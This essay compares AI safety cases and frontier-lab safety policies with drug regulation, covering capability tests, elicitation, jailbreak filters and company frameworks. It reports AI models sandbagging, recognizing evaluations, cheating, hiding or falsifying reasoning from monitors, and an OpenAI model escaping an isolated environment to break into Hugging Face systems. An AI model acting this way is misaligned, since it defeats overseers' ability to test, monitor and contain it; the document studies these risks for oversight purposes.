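| Risk models | The model does not make attackers much more capable in the most relevant scenarios | Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer overlooks them |
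| Proxy tasks | A model that scores below the threshold on these tasks could not help in the real scenario | Testers choose tasks that the model does badly on, or the combined scores do not reflect its full ability |
| Test results | The model scored below the threshold in every test setting | Testers made errors in running or interpreting the tests |
| Elicitation | Testers drew out the model's full ability | Attackers have better methods or data, or the model hides what it can do |

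A risk model is a scenario with an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, the attacker has some technical training but no background in security, and uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical systems such as energy or water supply. The AI model is too helpful if it lets this person perform like a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years' experience. Developers should test at least the easiest scenarios, because an AI model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

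The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver looks for a piece of text hidden in a practice system. They are easy to mark because the solver either finds the text or does not. To interpret the scores, testers need to know how well people at each skill level do without the model. They can then test the model alone, test it with occasional human help, or ask volunteers to attempt the exercises with its help.

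Under the template, the developer promises to watch for new kinds of attack after release and take the model offline if necessary. The developer does not claim that the model is unable to carry out such attacks, because nobody can design a test for an attack that nobody has thought of. The promise offers little protection once people have downloaded their own copies, because the developer cannot take those offline.

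### An invented example

Suppose a company wants to release a model called Heron. The company assembles 100 exercises and finds that people with technical training but no security background solve 10 of them using only web search. Apprentices solve 40. The company decides that Heron must score below 25, which is 15 below the apprentices' score.

After fine-tuning, Heron solves 12 exercises alone, and volunteers without a security background solve 18 with its help. The company concludes that Heron cannot raise such people to apprentice level. If the company gets similar results for its other scenarios and has a plan for new kinds of attack, it claims that Heron poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

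This conclusion follows only if every step holds. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, but suggest that later versions could assign probabilities. A reviewer who is 90 percent sure of each of six independent premises can be only 53 percent sure that all six are true (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). The other 47 percent is the chance that at least one premise is false, not the chance that the model is dangerous, because a harmless model can have a faulty safety case.

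### Who weighs the benefits

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the acceptable level of risk depends partly on a system's benefits. But they regard setting that level as a value judgement outside their paper's scope and assume that somebody has already made it with the benefits counted, so "benefits are not considered in the analysis".

The FDA makes this judgement for drugs, but developers have largely made it themselves for frontier models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published safety policies of 12 companies. Nine of the policies include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said stronger safeguards are needed. The companies wrote these thresholds themselves, so a company that profits from releasing a model can also decide how much risk the release justifies. A reviewer could check every claim in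 the company's safety case without learning how it weighed the benefits.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines an argument that Google DeepMind published about its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The company claimed that the model could not cause "severe harm" by secretly working against its developers, but did not define the term. It had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers replied that until society agrees on this, the company has to state which harms its claim covers.

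Leaving out benefits matters little for a model that is clearly too weak to do harm, just as a harmless pill has no risks for a benefit to offset. It matters more for a model close to the threshold. A model that speeds up vaccine research and a model that only writes jokes would have to pass the same test, although people might accept more risk for the first.

### OpenAI's test of an open model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. Safeguards offer little protection for such a model because users can train them away, so the developer has to rely mainly on the argument that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe.

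*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI, before releasing gpt-oss, tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise and several million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The company first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, which reduced its refusals to nearly zero, and then trained it to do better at biology and hacking.

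OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a model it had already judged to be below its "High" threshold in both biology and hacking. A model reaches the biology threshold if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and scored lower on the others. In hacking, it scored below o3, and neither model could complete the more realistic practice attacks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model did not reach the High threshold.

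This is a serious attempt to meet the demand for fine-tuning, and few outsiders could have matched it. But because gpt-oss was compared with o3, any mistake in OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3 would carry over to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning, and Clymer and colleagues consider its failure to draw out an ability weaker evidence that the model lacks it. For hacking, Wallace and colleagues also trained the model on another AI model's successful attempts, with little effect. They admit that their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and most of their tests were harmless proxies.

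OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to the dangers of open models that people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on this comparison alone, because several releases that each add a little risk could together reach a dangerous level.

### Incomplete lists of dangers

Developers can show only that a model lacks the dangerous abilities they thought to test for, and companies differ on which dangers they consider. METR found that biological weapons, hacking and automated AI research were the most common concerns in the 12 policies. Meta's policy covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons, while Google DeepMind's also covered manipulation and models that pursue their own goals. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18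 models from several companies for seven dangers, including AI agents that work together to commit fraud. None crossed the lab's "red lines" for intolerable risk, but in biology and chemistry the lab could not rule out that most had crossed its lower, early-warning "yellow lines".

A list of the abilities an attacker needs can also be wrong. According to Barrett and colleagues, Google DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm in secret only if it matched the most skilled humans at stealth and understood its own situation. The reviewers looked for cases of great harm without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a software error flooded the market with orders for 45 minutes.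 A model with access to systems like these might cause severe harm with just one bad change that nobody catches in time.

The CrowdStrike case supports the objection better than the Knight Capital case. The reviewers had to choose their own definition of severe harm, which included losses above $1 billion, and Knight Capital lost less than that. Because both cases were accidents, they do not show how easily a model could cause such harm on purpose, but they do cast doubt on the claim that only a highly skilled deceiver could cause it.

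Developers can ask outside experts to check their lists of scenarios, as Goemans and colleagues recommend. Six reviewers working about one day a week for three months found scenarios that Google DeepMind's published argument did not cover. They praised the company for laying out its argument unusually clearly, and said the argument's gaps reflected the state of the field.

### Proxy tasks that are too easy or too hard

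A model's failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if the task is no harder than causing the real harm. If the task is harder or requires different skills, a model could fail it and still help an attacker. If the task is much easier, a harmless model may pass it, and the developer can no longer use the test to show that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe.

By 2026, some hacking tests had become too easy. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its set of narrow hacking exercises, so the set could not measure the limits of their abilities. AISI has also used harder tests that require a long chain of steps, including a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It found that, with the same computing budget, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, while Anthropic's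 Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. The best single run reached step 22.

A task that is too difficult or too unlike the real danger is harder to detect, because the model fails it and the result looks reassuring. Barrett and colleagues judged that Google DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini could not reliably do the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use.

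METR replies that AI agents rarely do as well in the real world as they do in tests. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it therefore treated the test scores as rough upper limits on what the model could do in practice. This is reasonable for ordinary work, which is full of vague instructions and unexpected obstacles, but it is less reassuring about attackers, who can choose convenient targets and try again when they fail.

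### Weak elicitation

A test shows only the minimum that a model can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests "are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". Only seven of the 12 company policies that METR compared addressed how to draw out a model's full abilities.

Clymer and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can fail to do this if the training examples are too few or too similar, or if they show a method that does not suit the model. The training may also go wrong for technical reasons.

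A simpler problem is that testers stop too soon. AI models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and an agent that can use more tokens can make more attempts and correct more mistakes. In AISI's tests, models needed a budget of at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8 percent of the narrow hacking tasks. On the longer practice attacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent. An attacker could raise the budget by spending more money and would need no special skill.

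AISI also found that each doubling of the budget raises the success rate by about the same amount. Suppose the company that made Heron spent $5 on computing for each exercise, and each doubling adds four solved exercises out of 100. Heron's score at a budget of *B* dollars per exercise is then:

score = 12 + 4 × log₂(*B*/5)

The score passes the company's limit of 25 at about $48. At $1,000, the total budget that the template gives an attacker without a security background, Heron would solve about 43 exercises, more than the apprentices did. The company would have measured Heron's score correctly at $5 and still reached the wrong conclusion about what an attacker could do. The score might level off before $1,000, but the company would have to test this.

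OpenAI did look for such gains with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that taking the model's most common answer over many attempts at a biology question did not help. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the hardest hacking exercises. Needing that many attempts would probably deter someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system, but well-funded attackers could make them in private. These results may not apply to newer models, which gain more from larger computing budgets, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*.

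Goemans and colleagues suggest that testers keep improving their methods until further effort brings little gain, and then set thresholds low enough to allow for what they missed. How thorough they must be depends on the attacker. A developer can fairly easily match the efforts of a novice who has $1,000, but a government might have a secret collection of software flaws to train a model on.

### Models that recognize tests

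A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought existing models were very unlikely to be capable of it. To sandbag only during tests, a model would first have to recognize when it was being tested.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models are good at telling tests from real use. They collected 413 records of AI models taking tests and 333 of models in real use, and asked 12 models which were which. The models' AUC, the measure that Epic used for its sepsis model, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, well above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Of each company's models, the newest did best.

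Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested. This measures whether a model can recognize a test, but not whether it thinks about this unprompted or behaves differently as a result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research which found that models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. But it also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

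Testers have some ways to look for sandbagging. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote while working. METR concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, although the review found many cases of cheating. This method works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. METR also asks developers to complete a checklist, but an outside tester may still have to trust the developer. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's assurances that the company had not suppressed relevant abilities or trained the model in ways that would make the results misleading.

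Fine-tuning is another defence against sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues argue that a model could not resist training on successful examples unless its abilities had suddenly increased, and that developers can watch for such increases by comparing successive models. But fine-tuning can fail for other reasons. Barrett and colleagues complained that Google DeepMind had offered no proof that its model was not sandbagging.

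Part of the inability argument's appeal is that it is supposed to require no trust in the model's conduct. The argument loses this advantage if the model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests, because the developer would have to trust that it had not done so.

### Abilities added after release

A model can become more capable after testing, because users can train it further or add scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools, keep notes or divide a long task into parts. A developer that keeps the weights secure can repeat its tests and withdraw the model if necessary, but one that publishes them has to predict every important improvement before release.

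Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case with a buffer that allows for a year of expected progress in prompting and scaffolding, and for further training with about a tenth of the computing power used for the original training. Once improvements exceed the buffer, the developer has to prepare a new safety case. The buffer's size depends on forecasts, which may be wrong.

Developers also have to decide how long a test result remains valid for newer models. Barrett and colleagues report that Google DeepMind sets its alert levels low enough that, if one model stays below them, the company can assume that models developed before the next regular round of tests will not reach the dangerous level. Whether this assumption holds depends on how fast models improve. AISI measures progress in hacking by the length of the tasks that models can complete. The Decoder reports that this length doubled every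 67 to 91 days when models had a small token budget, and every 40 to 50 days when the budget was 20 times larger. At the midpoints of these ranges, 79 and 45 days, the length would grow roughly fivefold in six months with the small budget and more than sixteenfold with the larger one. A company that tested with the small budget could therefore leave far too small a safety margin for the models it builds next.

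## What developers must show once danger cannot be ruled out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models, because it could no longer be sure that the model was too weak to help someone build a weapon. By August OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had also acknowledged that their most powerful models might have dangerous abilities in biology, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch. A developer in this position cannot rely on the inability argument and has to show that its safeguards work.

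### The Claude Opus 4 decision

Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model needed "level 3" protections once it could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had judged an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below this threshold. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it did not conclude that it had. It added the protections, continued testing, and said it might remove them if the model turned out not to need them.

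The policy required Anthropic to use the stronger protections if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Missing evidence therefore counted against the model, as it does against a drug, but the consequence was much milder. Opus 4 went on sale with extra safeguards, whereas a drug with inconclusive trials stays off the market.

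This default makes sense if the safeguards work and do little harm when nobody needs them. An unnecessary filter wastes some computing power and blocks some innocent questions, which is much less serious than leaving out a filter whose absence could help someone kill thousands of people. The default also lets a company act at once instead of spending months deciding exactly how dangerous its model is. But the public's safety then depends on the safeguards, and Anthropic admitted that its first version was almost certainly imperfect. Anthropic also still needed the inability argument to determine that Opus 4 did not require the even stricter level 4 protections.

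### Safeguards as an efficacy claim

A developer that says its safeguards work is making an efficacy claim like a drug maker's, but about the safeguards rather than the model. For Opus 4, the claimed benefit was that the safeguards would stop the model from giving extended help with weapons, the use was ordinary access through Anthropic's products, and the population was people with basic technical training who keep trying to get such help. Google uses the drug regulators' word "efficacy" as well. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), it judges the remaining risk of a dangerous model partly from "evidence of efficacy" that it collects while developing and testing the safeguards.

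An efficacy claim is easier to support than a claim that nobody can cause harm by any route. With Opus 4, Anthropic focused mainly on universal jailbreaks, which are ways of writing requests that reliably get past all of a model's safeguards. It did not aim to block single facts that anyone can look up or to defend against every trick that sometimes works, and it did not promise that the model would never give a dangerous answer.

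Universal jailbreaks matter most because they can spare an attacker many failed attempts. Suppose an attacker needs ten separate answers to make a weapon, and the filter misses one dangerous request in 20. If the attacker repeats each request until it gets through, ten answers will take about 200 attempts on average. The filter will block about 190 of them, which gives the company many chances to notice and close the account. An attacker with a universal jailbreak might get each answer on the first attempt. A company that measured only its filter's average miss rate could overlook this danger.

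Anthropic's filters are AI models that scan users' requests and Claude's answers and block some immediately. Slower programs check conversations afterwards. The company also pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, and retrains the filters on similar examples. Vetted organizations can get exemptions for legitimate work.

### How the evidence compares with a controlled trial

Most of Anthropic's evidence came from adversarial testing, in which people try to defeat the safeguards. Testers found that universal jailbreaks took experts a lot of effort to discover, and that some jailbreaks made the model much less capable and so less useful to an attacker. They also found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic says it identified fixes.

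An AI developer can run a better comparison than a drug company in one respect, because it can send the same request to a model with and without its filter, while a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. Apart from random variation in the model's answers, any difference in how often dangerous answers get through must come from the filter.

Bacteria may take years to evolve resistance to an antibiotic, but someone who finds a new jailbreak can post it online the same day. A filter that passes a test may therefore fail it a month later. Anthropic planned to update its defences within days or weeks of finding a jailbreak. A regulator that approved the filter would also have to approve the company's ability to keep repairing it.

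The people who test a safeguard may also differ from those who would attack it to do harm. Testers earn a reward for reporting a jailbreak, whereas a terrorist would keep it secret. Anthropic also ran its reward programme on filters guarding Sonnet 3.7 before launch, and moved it to Opus 4 only on release. A drug company that tested one product and sold another would have to explain why the result carried over. Anthropic has a partial answer, since the filters are separate from the model they guard, but a more capable model might give an attacker more help in each answer the filters miss.

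Testers usually count dangerous answers as a surrogate for the outcome that matters, which is whether anyone uses the model to build a weapon. Researchers could measure something closer to that outcome with a randomized trial. They could recruit volunteers with basic scientific training, give half of them a guarded model and half an unguarded one, and ask independent judges to mark their progress on a harmless proxy task. They would have to decide in advance how large a difference between the groups would count as success. Anthropic's standard was that safeguards should be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous ability, and the company itself concluded that its safeguards met this standard.

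Filters block some harmless requests by mistake, and these false positives are like a drug's side effects. Anthropic called them inevitable, but said it had reduced them significantly and expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic. Its account of the filters gives no rate, though it refers readers to a separate report for fuller evidence. One reader of the AI Lab Watch post reported that Claude Opus stopped mid-sentence while discussing how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. The reader guessed that a mention of genetically engineered characters had triggered the biology filter.

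Even a low rate of wrongly blocked conversations can affect many people, because nearly all conversations are harmless. Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a model each day, 100 of them dangerous. A filter that catches 95 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks one harmless conversation in 1,000 would block 95 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one in 100 blocked conversations would be dangerous. By comparison, about one in eight patients who set off Epic's first sepsis alarm had sepsis. A less sensitive filter would block fewer harmless conversations but miss more dangerous ones, so a regulator would need to know both rates.

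After release, monitoring provides evidence about ordinary use, much as reports of side effects do for a drug. Anthropic can use its slower checks to estimate how often the filters fail and how often they block harmless requests. But if a new jailbreak fools both the filters and the checks, nobody counts the failure. Monitoring can also take a lot of computing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent.

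### More thresholds that developers could not rule out

Developers ran into this problem first in biology and later in hacking. In December 2025 OpenAI started planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk, and said it would rely on several layers of safeguards (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). In September 2026 it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach "Critical", the top level on its scale for hacking. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, and Astra models went on sale that autumn.

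Anthropic's policy set a threshold for AI research that required extra steps once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. But Anthropic (2026) added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for any frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. As with Opus 4, the company took a precaution and kept the model on sale.

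Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote its policy and replaced the threshold with a much higher one, which a model would meet if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, that Anthropic also stopped promising the "affirmative case" that the old threshold would have triggered. In it, the company would have argued that it had found the main risks of a model pursuing its own goals and reduced them to acceptable levels. The timing looks bad, though Anthropic had wider reasons for the rewrite and now includes some of the same material in other reports. By July it had revised the new threshold's definition twice and conceded that the threshold was hard to put into practice.

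### Anthropic's move to risk reports

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was roughly a pass-or-fail test. The company would test its models against set thresholds of ability, each of which required particular safeguards, and it was supposed to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. In 2024 it began to loosen this policy by replacing the fixed tests with a general argument that a model was far enough below each threshold. It also dropped a numerical safety buffer because the science was not good enough to calculate one with confidence.

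Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, drops the language that implied a pause. Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on what every developer does, and that if it paused while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace of development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Another reason, Williams and Freund report, is that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting this would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

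The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a risk report every three to six months. The report covers all publicly available models and any models in internal use that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. It must describe each threat, the evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards and how well they work, and the remaining risk. Anthropic must also say whether it believes the benefits justify that risk, and why.

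The policy still has thresholds, but crossing one no longer leads to a fixed list of safeguards. Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model crosses a threshold make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely, but it does not commit to doing this if other developers do not. Whatever its rivals do, it promises to keep its protections against biological and chemical weapons at least as strong as those it introduced with Opus 4. It also promises to delay development in some cases, for instance if its model has crossed the AI research threshold, it cannot yet make the strong argument, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match the model.

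Anthropic's policy explicitly weighs benefits, which makes it closer to drug regulation than the safety cases that left benefits out. But the policy sets no standard of evidence for benefits, while a drug maker has to support its claim of benefit with controlled trials. If Anthropic defends a release partly on the grounds that rivals create similar risks anyway, the benefits it discusses can include its own ability to contribute to safety research, whereas a drug maker could not count its own survival as a benefit to patients.

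Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because dropping the pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have alarmed the public and perhaps governments, while a report that finds high risk and defends the release anyway will attract less attention. They came to see the change more favourably, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy had an escape clause in case competitors did not take similar precautions. They also value the reports for explaining the company's decisions and for covering models that the public cannot use. Their argument that honesty is better than a promise nobody will keep is sensible, but the promise stated a default that outsiders could have held the company to.

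### Google's safety cases and OpenAI's staged review

Google has kept more of the older structure. It defines critical levels of ability in areas such as hacking, biological weapons and manipulation. If a model reaches none of these levels, Google treats its risk as acceptable, which is the inability argument. If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google develops safeguards, tests them and writes a safety case. It may release the model outside the company only after an internal body has found the remaining risk acceptable.

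In judging that risk, Google may consider what other companies have released. If a rival's model is equally dangerous and has weaker safeguards, Google reasons that its release adds little risk. That may be true of one release, but if every company reasons this way, the most careless developer sets the standard for all of them. Wallace and colleagues gave a similar warning about open models.

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, an OpenAI model escaped from an isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then rewrote its rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited this incident and early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. The company published its latest account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, in November.

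OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to customers, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust training alone to make a model behave well. Before staff use a model in their ordinary work, the company tests how it behaves and how easily people can monitor it. The model goes through further tests before release to customers, including some by outsiders for the most capable models.

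| | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google (April 2026) | OpenAI (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company has to show | Whether the benefits justify the remaining risk | Safeguards have made the risk acceptable, with a safety case at critical levels | The model and its safeguards are ready for the next stage |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | An internal governance body | Company leaders, with an advisory group and a board committee overseeing them |
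| If the evidence falls short | No automatic pause, but delay in some cases | No release outside the company | OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model |
| Outside review | Compulsory only in narrow cases | Where "required or appropriate" | Outside tests of the most capable models |

OpenAI has published some evidence of how its safeguards perform in real use. On September 20, a model in training gained limited internet access. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added further barriers. It says it can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Outsiders can learn more from these figures than from a general assurance that monitoring works,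 although the figures come from one incident that the monitors happened to catch.

OpenAI believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. But in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models show new and complex behaviour at each level of ability.

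### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it only to a limited group of users, because the model had proved very good at finding software flaws. In contrast, the company had released Opus 4 to the public despite uncertainty about its dangers.

Mythos was both useful and dangerous because it could find flaws, which defenders can repair and attackers can exploit. A filter that blocked all of this work would therefore remove much of the model's value. Limiting access is a safeguard based on who the user is rather than what they ask, so the company has to show that it can choose trustworthy users and keep others out. OpenAI's Daybreak and Rosalind programmes similarly offer vetted experts stronger abilities in cyber defence and biology.

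Anthropic's scaling policy had no threshold for hacking. Earlier versions had listed cyber operations as an ability the company was assessing, but Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic removed the reference in February, two months before it restricted Mythos. Anthropic thus seems to have held the model back by choice, not because the policy's thresholds required it. The company deserves credit for that, but a burden of proof is supposed to apply even when a developer would rather not be cautious.

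### Companies as judges of their own safeguards

Each company chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 barred the company from releasing a model with "High" abilities until it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal group advised on what this required, but OpenAI's leaders could overrule it. Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic will in effect be "grading its own homework", since it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports.

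The evidence that companies publish is also uneven. The AI Lab Watch post judged in 2025 that Anthropic and OpenAI had given decent evidence that their filters were fairly robust, though not a complete safety case. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards. xAI reported that its model answered no more than 1 percent of harmful requests even when testers used a jailbreak, but the post found that the model did not refuse direct questions about making a chemical weapon. xAI may have meant its safeguards to be narrower, but without more detail an outsider could not tell whether the gap was deliberate or a failure.

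The post also criticized a change that Anthropic made in May 2025, shortly before it had to meet its level 3 security standard. The company excluded from the standard theft by some insiders, meaning employees with access to the systems that run the model. The post suggested that Anthropic could not have met the standard otherwise. Anthropic gave a different reason in its policy's list of changes at the time. It wrote that relatively few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded one, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. This is a reasonable argument about where the risk lies, but a drug company would need someone else's agreement to change the definition of success just before its trial results came out.

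Anthropic says that no well-established organizations or procedures exist for checking reports like its own, so it is treating outside review as an experiment. It must bring in a reviewer if a model crosses the AI research threshold and the public report omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, can also demand a review. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They must keep the company's secrets, but it may not stop them from publishing criticism. A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

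OpenAI went further in one way in November 2026, when it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The plan includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. OpenAI has also supported California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Outside experts with access to the company's systems could find faults that a reader of its reports would miss. They still lack an FDA reviewer's power to refuse permission, so their influence depends on what they can publish and whether OpenAI acts on it.

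### Staff doubts about the strongest models

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that were far more powerful than those on sale and had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

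Monitoring may become less reliable as models improve. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide the written reasoning that monitors check, or make it misleading. If so, a monitor could report fewer problems because a model had become better at concealing them, and the company might mistake this for better safeguards. Drug trials do not have this problem, because a drug cannot detect what researchers are measuring.

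The employees have access to evidence that the public lacks, though their views are not a measurement and Mills's anonymous sources may not be typical of their colleagues. Several said they feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. In autumn 2026, OpenAI shelved a model because of doubts about the model's behavior.

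One proposal inside the companies is to keep the strongest models for internal use and sell only products built with them. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face breach supports this view, because the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A burden of proof that applied only before sale, as it does for most products, would not have covered that model.

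By December OpenAI had proposed that all leading developers agree to show, at each threshold of ability, that they have adequate safeguards before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not yet specified the threshold or what a company must do to pass.

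## How proving a benefit differs from ruling out a danger

An efficacy claim is about average results in one defined group, while a hazard-exclusion claim covers every user and every method, so the two need different amounts of evidence. A poor test also tends to hurt a developer trying to prove a benefit and help one trying to rule out a hazard.

The Swedish mammography trial supported its main claim with one large comparison, even though radiologists with AI support still missed some cancers. But no single comparison could prove that nobody can build a weapon with a model's help.

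Developers can make a hazard-exclusion claim easier to test by weakening it, for instance by claiming only that a model raises attackers' success rate by no more than a stated amount. Like an efficacy claim, this concerns an average, and statisticians know how to test it. But someone then has to decide how much extra harm to tolerate.

### Two trials and the chance of a false success

Drug trials are usually designed so that a useless drug has at most a 2.5 percent chance of seeming to work. Prasad and Makary use this limit to explain why the FDA used to want two trials. Of 10,000 useless drugs, about 250 would seem to work in a single trial, but only about six would seem to work in both of two independent trials (0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600).

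The chance that an approved drug is useless is a different figure, because it also depends on how many of the drugs that companies test work. Suppose they test 1,000 drugs, 100 of which work, and a trial detects a working drug 90 percent of the time. After one trial each, 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones have favourable results, so about one favourable result in five is wrong. After a second trial, 81 working drugs and probably no more than one useless drug have passed both. The second trial removes nearly all the remaining useless drugs, but it also removes nine that work.

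The multiplication is valid only if the trials are independent. The FDA's 2026 draft guidance warns that exact copies of a trial can share a design flaw, so two different trials may be more persuasive. For example, one trial of a diabetes drug might enrol people who rely on diet and exercise, and another people who already take two or three medicines. But if both trials lose track of the patients who do badly, both results can be wrong in the same direction, and the figure of 1 in 1,600 no longer applies.

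### What a clean record proves

A danger test that goes well for the developer produces no successes at all. Suppose an attack works with probability *p* each time someone tries it, and the attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

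Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to remind doctors of the rule of three, because surgeons were boasting of having no deaths in their operations. The rule works for more than about 30 cases. Aronson applies it to side effects in *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three*. If nobody in a study of 100 people has a given reaction, up to 3 percent of later patients still might.

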